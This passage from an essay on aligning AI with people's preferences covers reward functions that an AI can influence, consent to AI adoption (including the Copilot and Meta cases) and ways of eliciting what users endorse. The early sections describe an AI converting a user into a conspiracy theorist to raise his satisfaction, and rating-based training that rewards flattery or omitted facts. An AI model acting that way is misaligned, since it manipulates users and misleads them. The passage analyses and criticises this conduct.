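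Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time, including in response to an AI's actions. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If there are at least three rounds, a system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, measured by his values at the time, does best by converting him.

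Most people would call this manipulation, but the numbers alone don't show that it is. They could equally describe a boy who hates his first violin lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. So developers need to decide whose evaluation counts, and the paper compares eight ways of deciding:

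| What the system tries to maximise | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, as the person feels it then | The system may gain by making her easier to satisfy |
| Her final self's approval of everything that happened | Any influence is fine if it wins her over in the end |
| Her original self's approval | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Approval by the selves she would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping her change for the better |
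| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her preferences develop | Often the system can do nothing |
| Satisfaction with the next step only | It still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Approval by one "correct" version of her | Someone has to choose the correct version |
| Results that every possible version of her likes at least as much as having no AI | Often the system can do nothing |

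Relying on the original self has another problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a man named Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

Training on people's ratings comes close to using the final self's approval. Raters judge a finished answer, so training rewards whatever won them over, which can include flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient facts. A thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation has the same weakness. The man whose chatbot convinces him that his colleagues are spying on him rates it only after he believes this. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that such training treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

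Developers can't easily avoid the problem by choosing when to collect the ratings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that ratings record people's preferences at one time, so a model trained on them continues to serve those preferences while its users and the world change. Frequent retraining on new feedback, such as the five-hour cycle behind the coding model Composer, keeps the record up to date, but the system then learns from people it has already influenced. If Ana has come to like drafts because of the assistant, new ratings will only confirm that she likes them.

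*Constructive Alignment* tries to control this influence with a set of limits. One of them requires that the person endorse the course of events afterwards:

J(τ) ≤ ε

Here J, the score from "The question and the terms it needs", measures her final self's dissatisfaction instead of her support. It is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. ε is the most dissatisfaction that developers will tolerate. On its own, this limit has the same flaw as the final self's approval.

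The paper therefore adds a limit on influence. Developers estimate how Ana's preferences would develop under some baseline, such as having no assistant or having a human helper. They then cap how far the assistant may move her from that path, at any one time and in total. The assistant also must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. Under these rules, an assistant couldn't win her approval by changing her completely or by convincing her that her mother can't recognise a draft.

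But a cap on change doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. An assistant that taught Ana to enjoy writing letters might move her further from the baseline than one that gradually made her lazy. The baseline itself can also be bad, for example if she would have become addicted to something even without AI. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges this, and leaves open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and where to set the limits. The formulas are useful because they make these decisions explicit, but developers still have to make them.

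### Serving a role instead of a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI should follow the norms that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should follow the norms of a good assistant. The paper argues that many raters already apply standards of this kind. When a company asks which of two answers is more helpful, a rater can judge their helpfulness without wanting either answer for themselves.

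An assistant can still reasonably aim to satisfy people's preferences in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to weigh one consideration against another. Ana's messages about trains are probably such a task. Beyond these tasks, a good assistant would be careful about assuming that a preference in one setting holds in another, so it wouldn't conclude from her train messages that she wants it to draft condolences. It would help her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It would sometimes put her values ahead of her immediate request, for instance by trying to talk her out of sending an angry message, and it would consider her brother and mother too.

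This description is attractive but leaves a lot undecided. Two people could agree that an assistant should respect Ana's values and still disagree about whether it should fill her message box unasked. The paper says it can't give a definitive list of norms and that society will have to settle them. An assistant that followed the norms would still face the same problems in inferring each user's preferences, though less would depend on the result.

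Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that preferences are the wrong target but object to negotiating the replacement, because people with bad values may negotiate a standard based on those values. They would instead set a minimum standard in advance, requiring an AI to be good at solving the user's actual problem within strict limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would judge the AI by results, such as whether a relationship recovers, rather than by ratings. Because a system trained on results could learn to tell helpful lies, Kazeev and Phan make honesty a limit that good results can't outweigh.

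Their proposal handles Ana's quarrel fairly well. Her assistant would get credit if she and her brother were speaking again a month later, no matter how she rated its draft at midnight. The proposal gives less guidance on whether she should write to her mother herself, since Kazeev and Phan leave legitimate trade-offs to the people concerned. They also defend their minimum standard as what people want from AI when they reflect on it, so their argument still relies partly on considered attitudes.

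Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think the problem is how developers represent values. A ranking of options can't show whether someone chose out of conviction, social pressure or addiction. Economists can exclude suspect choices, as Bernheim and Rangel do, but they need an outside standard to decide which choices are suspect. Some developers instead describe values in ordinary language, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Edelman and colleagues warn that vague principles fail in new situations and need constant patching, and that political slogans can end up among them.

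Edelman and colleagues would rather record values in a structured form that includes why a person cares about something. An assistant might then recognise that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy, not the longest possible life. If Ana's assistant had a record that she writes to her mother to stay close to her, it could infer that a drafted message might do for telling her mother a train time but not for wishing her a happy birthday. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

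Whatever target a company chooses, its promise to serve users' long-term interests means little until it says what it will do when those interests conflict with its usage figures. The maker of Ana's assistant, for example, could commit to giving no reward in training when a user sends a draft she didn't request, and to testing each new version on a random group of users whose message boxes start empty. It could also commit to not releasing a version that raised acceptance only among people who found a draft already waiting.

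## Whether adopting AI counts as consenting to it

The maker of Ana's assistant could reply that it doesn't need to work out what she prefers, because she consented to the assistant by installing it, accepting its terms and using it every day since. If that is right, the company may carry on even if her log is a poor guide to her preferences.

### How permission differs from preference

Consent, unlike a preference alone, changes what other people may do. A neighbour who repaints Ana's front door without asking has no right to do so, even if she loves the colour.

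Acquiescence weakens the argument from consent less than it weakens the argument from adoption, because people can validly agree to something without judging it better than the alternative. Someone who takes in a neighbour's parcel because refusing would be awkward has still agreed to take it in. Whether Ana's acquiescence counts as consent depends on what she knew and how hard it was to refuse.

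Lawyers and medical ethicists usually hold that a person consents only if she knows roughly what she is agreeing to and agrees voluntarily. She must also have some way to refuse and be competent, which a small child or a very drunk adult is not. If the arrangement continues for years, she should normally be able to change her mind.

Consent also has a limited scope. A patient who agrees to an operation on her left knee hasn't agreed to one on her right knee. Ana may have agreed to let the assistant read her messages to draft replies, but that agreement doesn't cover the assistant telling an advertiser that her father is ill. If page 30 of the terms allows this, her click on "accept" is weak evidence that she knew.

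### Consent without words

Much AI use begins without anyone signing or clicking anything, so the argument that users consent to AI often has to rely on tacit consent. John Locke gave the classic account in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He thought governments got their authority from the consent of the governed, but hardly anyone had ever promised to obey one. He therefore argued that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws while doing so, even if only by travelling on the highway.

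Locke thought this kind of consent was limited. He argued that living quietly under a country's laws doesn't make a person a member of that society, because membership requires an express promise. By the same reasoning, Ana's use of the assistant might commit her to its ordinary rules, such as not sharing her account, without making her a supporter of the company's plans for AI.

David Hume argued in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that staying in a country shows consent only if a person believes he has a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't freely leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he left it. He argued that staying aboard doesn't show that this man consents to the captain's authority.

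Most AI users could stop without grave harm, but their consent can still be in doubt. A person whose software gains an AI feature overnight never decided to adopt it, though she may be able to stop using it. A person whose job depends on an AI tool may have known exactly what she was adopting and still be unable to give it up.

In "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons asked when silence does express consent. He imagines a chairman who tells the board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the members have thereby agreed. Simmons thinks silence counts under these conditions:

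1. People know that they are in a situation that calls for consent or refusal.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely harmful consequences for them.

If people lack the knowledge that conditions 1 to 3 require, their silence may only mean that they didn't realise a decision was being made. Simmons concludes that continuing to live in a country doesn't count as consent to its government, because nobody has put the choice to the residents. He also distinguishes consent from approval. A citizen can be proud of her government without having consented to it, and a user can love her chatbot without having agreed to everything its maker does.

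### Choosing AI, meeting it and having to use it

Suppose Ana compares a few chatbots, downloads one and asks it about her tax form. She has consented by acting, so nobody has to interpret her silence. Her consent covers the answer, the company's processing of her question to produce it, and the risk of mistakes she has heard about, but it doesn't obviously cover much else.

She then searches for a pharmacy's opening hours, and an AI summary appears above the results, with no setting to remove it. Her continued searching isn't consent to the summaries, because nobody asked her anything or gave her a way to object, as Simmons's first two conditions require. The search company could say that she is free to use another search engine, but even if switching is easy, she would have to give up search results she wants in order to avoid a summary she doesn't want.

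The company hasn't necessarily wronged her. A supermarket can move the bread without asking its customers, and a search company may not need permission to rearrange a page. But even if it doesn't need its users' consent, it shouldn't claim to have it.

Finally, Ana's employer announces that from March all staff must write their reports with an AI tool. She knows what is changing and when, but she could lose her job if she refuses. How serious that is depends on whether she could easily find another. By taking the job she also agreed to follow reasonable instructions, which probably include instructions about software, so the employer may well be entitled to insist.

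That entitlement comes from her employment contract and concerns her work. If the tool's maker counts her among the millions who have chosen AI, it treats her employer's decision as hers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has a similar concern about personal data. In guidelines from 2020, it considers employees unlikely to consent freely when their employer asks to process their data.

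### What European law counts as consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets stricter conditions for consent than Simmons does. Consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Recital 32, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count. A person must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it.

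In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged is not valid consent to online tracking. The case was against Planet49, whose online lottery showed entrants a box already ticked to let the company store cookies and track their browsing. The judges reasoned that nobody could tell in practice whether a person who left the tick in place had agreed, or had never read the text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't enough either, since consent to tracking had to be specific.

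An observer who sees Ana leave a draft in place faces the same uncertainty. The court resolved it against the company by requiring businesses that rely on consent to ask for it in a way that lets them tell agreement from inattention. This is a sensible rule for AI products generally, though the GDPR imposes it only for personal data. A company doesn't need consent under the GDPR just to add a chatbot to a word processor, and the main disputes about such additions have arisen under consumer law.

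### The disputes over Copilot

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes programs such as Word and Excel. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the personal and family plans in Australia in October 2024 and worldwide in January 2025, and raised the plans' prices. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025.

According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers whose plans renewed automatically that they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. The personal plan rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars a year and the family plan from 139 to 179. But customers could also move to a "Classic" plan, which kept their existing features and price but didn't include Copilot. Microsoft left this plan out of two emails and a blog post.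 To find it, customers had to open their account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. Reports from customers who had found it were critical in alerting the regulator.

If this account is correct, most of Simmons's conditions may have been met, but customers didn't know how to refuse Copilot without giving up Word. Their renewals would also be a misleading measure of demand for AI. The regulator believes that many customers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it, but doesn't estimate how many.

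Microsoft disputes the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out Microsoft's defence. Microsoft admits that the emails and the blog post didn't mention Classic, but argues that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model". On this view, Copilot was part of what subscribers had already signed up for. Microsoft describes Classic as a temporary offer to customers who were about to leave. It also points out that its emails told customers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions, and that another blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic.

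Microsoft is partly right about what subscribers consent to. People who subscribe to software expect it to change, and nobody wants to approve every security fix. But expecting updates doesn't clearly mean they have agreed to pay 45% more for an assistant they may not want, even if, as Microsoft says, this was the first real price rise in about a decade. Maddocks expects the defence to struggle, because a good reason for adding Copilot doesn't excuse leaving an option out of a message about customers' choices. The court had not ruled as of July 2026.

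The Italian Competition Authority (2026) also opened an investigation into the same change in June, partly because Microsoft appears to have moved customers to the more expensive plan by default. It is considering whether the way Microsoft told them was an "aggressive practice" that unduly restricted their freedom of choice. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a case in July. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* explains that customers there got Copilot free until their subscription period ended, then moved automatically to the higher price unless they switched or cancelled. A personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026). The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026) says the authority has made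 no finding, and the Italian authority hasn't announced one either.

These cases are mainly about whether Microsoft gave customers clear information, and no regulator has argued that a company needs customers' consent to AI as such. If the first email had listed all the options and most people had ignored it, regulators would have had much less to complain about. But the renewals would still have been weak evidence that people wanted Copilot, given how strongly defaults affected savers in the pension experiments.

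### Training on people's posts

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would soon start training AI on the public posts of its adult users in the EU, unless they objected. Under the GDPR, failing to object isn't consent. But it also lets companies use personal data without consent on other grounds. One is a "legitimate interest", such as developing a product, provided that the use is necessary and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest.

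A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts, and the court refused on 23 May 2025. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a law firm's approving account, reports that the judges accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for the training. They considered the chance to object an important safeguard because users had six weeks to do so and the average user could do it easily. They also held that people who mention their own health or politics in a public post have made that information public themselves.

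This was an urgent decision made without a full trial, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The judges were less certain about sensitive details that people post about others. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that they intended to refer that question to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to trial.

The court decided that Meta didn't need its users' agreement to the training, so the ruling doesn't show that they agreed. Users who said nothing may still have come close to consenting in Simmons's sense, because they had notice, several weeks to object, an easy way to do so and no obvious penalty for objecting. But that depends on whether they read the notice, and someone without an account who appears in a friend's post would have had no reason to receive one.

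In June 2025, a court in Amsterdam reached a different result for one man, temporarily barring Meta from using his data, mainly because the use would be irreversible. It didn't decide the underlying legal questions. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* says that he considered the chance to opt out insufficient, and that the court found his conduct as a whole showed that he didn't consent. Irreversibility is a problem for consent to AI training more generally, because a person can withdraw permission for future use, but developers can't easily remove what a model has already learned from her posts.

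Austria's Supreme Court was stricter about sensitive data in a case on personalised advertising. JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* (2025) reports that the court required Meta to get explicit opt-in consent before processing information about matters such as health, political opinions and sexual orientation. The judges rejected Meta's argument that it doesn't collect such data intentionally and can't separate it from other data. The ruling doesn't necessarily conflict with the one from Cologne, since it also covered data that users had not published and that Meta gathered through other companies' websites.

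EU governments want to write the legitimate-interest approach into the GDPR. On 21 October 2026, they agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification of the rules. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that, under the change, companies could use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Many already do, but whether this is legal is disputed. *AI*, a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, objects that the change would also cover people who have never been an AI company's customers. The change isn't law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. If it passes, more companies will be able to train on people's data lawfully, but that won't mean those people consented.

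### Boarding a bus

A defender of the argument from consent could object that these requirements are too strict. When Ana boards a bus, she agrees to pay the fare without signing anything or reading the conditions of carriage. People constantly consent by conduct, and ordinary life would be impossible if they couldn't.

This is a good reply, and it covers much AI use. If Ana presses a button marked "draft", she has consented to a draft. Making her fill in a form each time would be silly, and she would probably learn to click without reading.

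But the bus is an easy case, because Ana knows roughly where it goes, can get off at the next stop, and is mostly agreeing for herself. Even in everyday cases like this, courts limit what conduct can commit a person to. Francis Thornton took a ticket from a machine at a London car park and was later injured there. The owner relied on a notice inside that excluded liability for injuries. In 1970, England's Court of Appeal held that the notice didn't bind Thornton, because the owner hadn't done enough to draw such an unusual term to his attention.

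Even the company doesn't know some of the terms people accept when they use AI. Developers can retrain a model many times after a customer signs up, so she may end up with an assistant very different from the one she chose. Nobody yet knows how using an assistant for ten years affects a person's writing. People can consent to uncertainty, as volunteers in drug trials do, but researchers tell those volunteers what is still unknown, watch for harm and let them leave.

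Leaving can also become harder with time. In her first week, Ana could delete the assistant and lose nothing. Three years later, it holds her records, she is out of practice at writing, and her relatives may expect instant replies. She agreed freely at first, but her later use is weaker evidence that she still agrees. The company could make leaving easier by letting her take her records elsewhere, though she would still be out of practice at writing.

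AI also affects people who never chose to use it. When Ana's assistant reads a family conversation, it also processes her mother's messages, and Ana can't consent to that for her mother. An illustrator who loses work because publishers use AI images hasn't consented either. This alone doesn't show that anyone has wronged the illustrator, since a new bakery can take customers from an old one without asking permission. But the publishers' consent can't justify what happens to the illustrator, so anyone defending the change needs a different argument.

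Some changes are so gradual that nobody presents them as a choice. Suppose Ana's assistant starts by correcting her spelling. A year later it suggests words, then finishes her sentences, then writes whole messages, and eventually it answers her cousins without showing her the replies. She may have clicked "OK" at every stage, fully informed about that stage, without ever considering whether to hand over her correspondence. The company could ask her once a year whether she wants this, comparing what the assistant does now with what it did when she installed it. That would work for one user and one product, but not for a slow change in how schools teach or how newspapers find readers, because no single company is making that change and no single user can consent to it.

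### Agreeing to a product and authorising a social change

Suppose 100 million people adopt chatbots, and each of them is well informed and could easily have refused. Each has consented to her own use, but not to universities abandoning essays or firms hiring fewer trainees. Such changes may result from everyone's combined use, and each person had a say only over her own. Similarly, people who bought cars agreed to own one, but nobody asked them, or their neighbours who couldn't drive, whether to build cities around parking.

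Societies authorise social changes through elections, laws and regulators, sometimes helped by public deliberation (discussed in "Asking groups to deliberate"). Unlike individual consent, these procedures can bind people who voted against the result. Requiring every person's consent would be unreasonable, because a single objector could then block any change.

The argument from consent fails, but AI companies may have another justification. Hume thought people should obey governments they had never agreed to, because society couldn't survive without government. A supporter of AI could similarly argue that AI does enough good to justify its effects on people who never agreed to it. That may be true of some uses, such as finding new medicines. But the supporter would have to show what the benefits are and who bears the burdens, and the number of users would be only a small part of that evidence.

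## Asking individuals what they endorse

The maker of Ana's assistant could ask her what she wants instead of guessing. But people often describe their preferences poorly. In two recent experiments, researchers could predict people's choices slightly better from their other choices than from their descriptions of those preferences.

### When choices predict better than descriptions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain prize or an 80% chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing, and the agent's decisions could earn them money, so they had a reason to write clearly. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

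The researchers then tested how well Claude Opus 4.5 could predict the new choices from different information:

| What the AI received | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy lottery pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

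Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as they came from the harder pairs. But the AI got only about 0.4 more predictions right out of 13 with a person's choices than with their instructions.

The AI-written instructions show that words can convey nearly as much as choices. People didn't find the right words, and they wrote about a sixth as much as the AI did. They also couldn't tell which method served them better. When Ellis and Huang asked them to hand over either their choices or their instructions, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better option, which could be chance.

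Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied a decision closer to Ana's. They showed 50 people who regularly handle email at work pairs of imaginary emails and asked which they would rather have AI help them answer. The emails differed in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. People tended to want help with emails that took more effort to answer, while urgency made almost no difference on average. Yet when they ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first.

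A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices. Equal weights did slightly better, at 58.9%, and weights based on the choices themselves reached 61.3%. Lai and colleagues call the mismatch between rankings and choices a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong because people ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. The researchers also seem to have fitted the choice-based weights to the same choices they then predicted.

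People still greatly overstated how much urgency influenced their use of AI. Lai and colleagues suggest that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking. If so, asking people why they use AI may not reveal the motive that matters for acquiescence.

### Why predicting choices isn't enough

Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from which suggestions users accept rather than from a settings page. For Ana, that would mean going back to her log. But both experiments test only how well each method predicts people's choices, so neither can show which method better captures what people endorse.

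Suppose Ana tells her assistant never to draft condolences and then, half asleep, sends three that it drafted. By the experiments' standard, her instruction was wrong three times, but Ana might say the instruction was right and she failed to follow it.

The same thing could have happened with the lotteries. Written instructions worked worst for people whose choices showed the inconsistency in Allais's puzzle. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have complicated tastes that are hard to put into words. But some of them may have written down a rule they believed in and then broken it, as Savage did when he first answered Allais's puzzle. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when what they say differs from what they choose, for example because they are impatient or want to look good.

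The experiments show that people are poor at stating general rules about what they want. It makes sense to start from particular cases, which they may be better at judging.

### An interview that builds a personal model

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a system that interviews someone and turns the conversation into a model of that one person's judgments. The interview has five steps:

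1. The person picks a value, such as respect, and comments on a few very different examples of how a computer-controlled character might behave.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is going by and suggests others to consider.
3. The person says which features matter and why. Anyone who has had a change of mind can go back and judge the examples again.
4. The system asks about a new example whose answer it finds hard to predict.
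5. A language model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases as the person would.

In step 4, the system looks for the example with the highest uncertainty. If it gives a probability p that the person will call the behaviour respectful, its uncertainty is:

1 − |p − (1 − p)|

An example with a p of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with a p of 0.5 has the maximum uncertainty of 1. The system would therefore ask about the second example, because an answer there would give it more information.

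In one study, 21 people judged whether a character was behaving respectfully as it picked apples near its neighbours' orchards. The interviews took 16 minutes on average. The resulting models scored 68% at predicting people's judgments of new cases, compared with 59% for a version that collected comments without the reflective questions. In a study of nine people judging dilemmas for self-driving cars, the corresponding scores were 65% and 53%. Both samples were small, and the system ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

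Reflection isn't always the most accurate method. Simple models trained on 30 of a person's judgments, with no conversation, reached 79% accuracy on the car dilemmas but only 59% on the orchard task, perhaps because people had more varied and complicated ideas of respect. An interview is therefore most useful when people disagree and a developer can't ask each of them about dozens of cases.

This method comes closer to measuring endorsement than the lottery and email experiments do, because people judged after reflecting and neither answer saved them effort. But they gave their judgments in the same session, so we don't know whether they would have judged the same way a week later. Only 8 of the 30 people went back to reconsider the first examples.

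The interviewer may also influence people's views. Several participants changed their definition of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't thought of. This may have been useful reflection, but it could also make the system look more accurate than it is. People judged the test cases after the interview, so their answers would be easier to predict if the system had persuaded them to adopt its ideas. Researchers could check for this by giving different people different suggestions. If Ana's conclusions depended on which suggestions she got, they would be weak evidence of what she wants.

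An AI interviewer could also push Ana into having an opinion. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to AI advice almost stopped declining to answer, though they asked for advice less often when money was at stake. If Ana has no view about drafts, her developer needs to know, because she may just have been going along with them. The interviewer should therefore ask what she thinks before suggesting anything, and accept "I don't know" as an answer.

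### Ratings after a delay

Ana's midnight thumbs-up for the message to her brother would have been stronger evidence of what she wanted if she had given it on Friday. A developer could collect such ratings by choosing some of her messages at random and showing them to her again a few days later. She would see the draft she sent beside an alternative, such as a shorter draft or a note suggesting that she wait, and say which she now prefers. She needs to see an alternative because she might be content with what she sent and still prefer something else.

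To measure the effect of the delay, the developer could ask a random half of users immediately and the other half after a week. Suppose 85% of the first group and 60% of the second are glad they sent the draft. Because the groups were chosen at random, the delay probably explains most of the difference. Users in the second group may have calmed down, heard back from the brother, or just forgotten details, so the developer should also ask why people changed their minds, to distinguish objections to the draft from disappointment with the outcome.

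People's later explanations of their choices call for some caution. In Lai and colleagues' study, 20% of the reasons people gave while choosing mentioned urgency, compared with 66% of their answers in a survey afterwards. People named nearly three times as many reasons in the survey, which probably explains most of the rise, rather than a change in what they remembered.

Developers can also ask about a longer period instead of a single message. In a two-month experiment with different ways of ranking social media posts (Northwestern University, 2026), researchers asked participants every week about their experience of the platform. Weekly questions could help detect a product that people enjoy minute by minute but resent by the end of the week. They don't show which posts or answers caused the resentment, so a developer would need to ask about individual items too.

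### Limits people set for themselves

People can also show what they endorse by deciding in advance what they will be able to do later. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2021) with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that measured their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Once they reached a limit, that app stopped working, and in most cases they couldn't override this immediately. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise one while scrolling. These participants were in the same position as Ana when she decides on Sunday what should happen on Wednesday.

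The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them, according to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, the group's use of social media and a few other tempting apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits strict enough to restrict their use. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Their willingness to pay for fewer options is hard to explain unless they thought they would otherwise use their phones more than they wanted to.

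Some participants may have just gone along with the limits. The surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect the feature would have had less effect without this help. People can also accept a restriction to please a researcher, or because they haven't understood it. These explanations are less plausible for limits that people kept for 12 weeks than for a single decision. The limits also had larger effects on people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down.

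The experiment also gives some support to the argument from adoption. Before it began, about 42% of participants said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. People who could have blocked the apps entirely kept about 84% of their use, and people can want to use a product less while still valuing it highly.

Limits could reveal similar conflicts in AI use. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students. All of them got automatic tips from an AI, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button for help at any time. That group improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. Its members asked for help about 5 times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although many later said that pressing the button made training less rewarding.

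The platform decided who had the button, so we don't know how many students would have given it up. The researchers could have asked students every Sunday whether they wanted it for the coming week. If students had often said no but pressed it constantly when they had it, their use would have been a poor guide to what they endorsed.

Someone might want a limit even if she usually resists temptation. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that having AI available can leave a researcher worse off even if she never uses it, because resisting it takes effort. Ana might delete an AI draft of a message to her aunt, write her own, and still wish the draft hadn't been there, but her log would record only that she wrote the message.

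But a user who turns down a limit isn't necessarily happy with her use. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains that people who know they will face temptation tend to want commitment, while people who know they face uncertainty prefer to keep their options open. Those who don't recognise their own situation are unlikely to pay for either. Ana might sensibly refuse to lock drafts away because she can't tell which evenings she will be working. But if she refuses because she is sure she will write every message herself, and then never does, she probably misjudged how tempting the drafts would be.

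A limit also has to be strict enough to work without trapping her. *SwitchTube* (2026) calls this a universal problem for such tools, and notes that people can easily ignore the limits in Apple's Screen Time. Ana's assistant could make her wait ten minutes before overriding her own rule, which would let her send an urgent message without making the rule effortless to ignore.

Users may need to see how a system works before they know what limits they want. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), after researchers revealed the strategy behind a chatbot participants had been talking to, 12 of the 22 asked for constraints they could control, such as being able to tell it not to probe so deeply on days they were tired.

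Trying a limit before choosing it also helps. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write with six deliberately inconvenient chatbots, including one that made them draft their own response before it replied. All six made people feel that the writing was more their own, but took more time and work. The same restriction helped some people and got in the way of others, depending on what they were trying to do. Because the researchers imposed these restrictions, the results don't show who would choose them. Still, a week with the chatbot that requires a draft first would teach Ana more about the trade-off than a description would.

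### A feed ranked by what users say they want

Social media companies have for years had to choose between asking users what they want and observing what they do. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested what would happen if Twitter (now X) ranked posts by whether users said they wanted to see them, instead of by engagement such as replying or lingering. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users: the ten that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They then asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

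Overall, users liked the posts Twitter's algorithm chose slightly more than those in a list of recent posts, so engagement carried some information about what people wanted. But they liked the political posts the algorithm chose less than the political posts on the recent list. It also showed them more anger and more hostility towards the other political side.

The researchers then built a third feed for each user. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of about 20 posts. This feed contained less anger and political hostility than Twitter's, and its posts made readers feel happier.

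However, the feed removed posts from the other side more than it removed hostility in general. Users saw fewer attacks on their own side, but about the same share of political posts attacked their opponents. A feed like this could reinforce what people already believe.

Some users may sincerely want to hear mostly from people who agree with them. In that case, the method measured what they wanted, and the objection is to premise 3, that AI should serve people's preferences. Others might want a different feed if they thought about what they were missing. The survey can't be used to tell these two groups apart, because it recorded stated preferences rather than considered attitudes. People rated about 20 posts in a row and had little reason to reflect on any of them.

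The published version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a partial remedy. When a user gave several posts the same score, the researchers put the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of posts from the user's own side, but it also lets the designer's view of hostility decide some of what people see. Nobody used any of these new feeds. Twitter has far more than 20 posts to choose from, perhaps including some polite ones from the other side, so a real feed based on users' answers could turn out better or worse.

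### How the methods compare

The studies didn't test these methods against one another, so some of the entries below are judgments:

| Method | What the person knows when answering | Stability on repeat | Cost to the person | Openness to social display | Risk that an AI interviewer shapes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | Whatever comes to mind | Unknown | A few minutes | High | Low, unless AI helps with the writing |
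| Rating items at once | The item, but not its consequences | Probably varies with mood | Seconds per item, but many items | Moderate | Low |
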